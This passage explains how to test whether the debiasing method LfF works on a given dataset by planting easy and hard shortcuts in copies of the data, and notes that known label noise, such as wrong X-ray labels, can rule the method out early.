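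A partial check is to plant an easy-to-learn shortcut in one copy of the user's data and a hard-to-learn one in another, then see whether LfF gives high weights to the examples that conflict with each. This would show how LfF behaves with that network and task, but not whether the unknown shortcut resembles either planted one. The other rows are useful before any training. For example, a hospital that knows 5% of its X-ray labels are wrong could immediately rule out LfF, or clean the labels with a method that doesn't discard hard examples.
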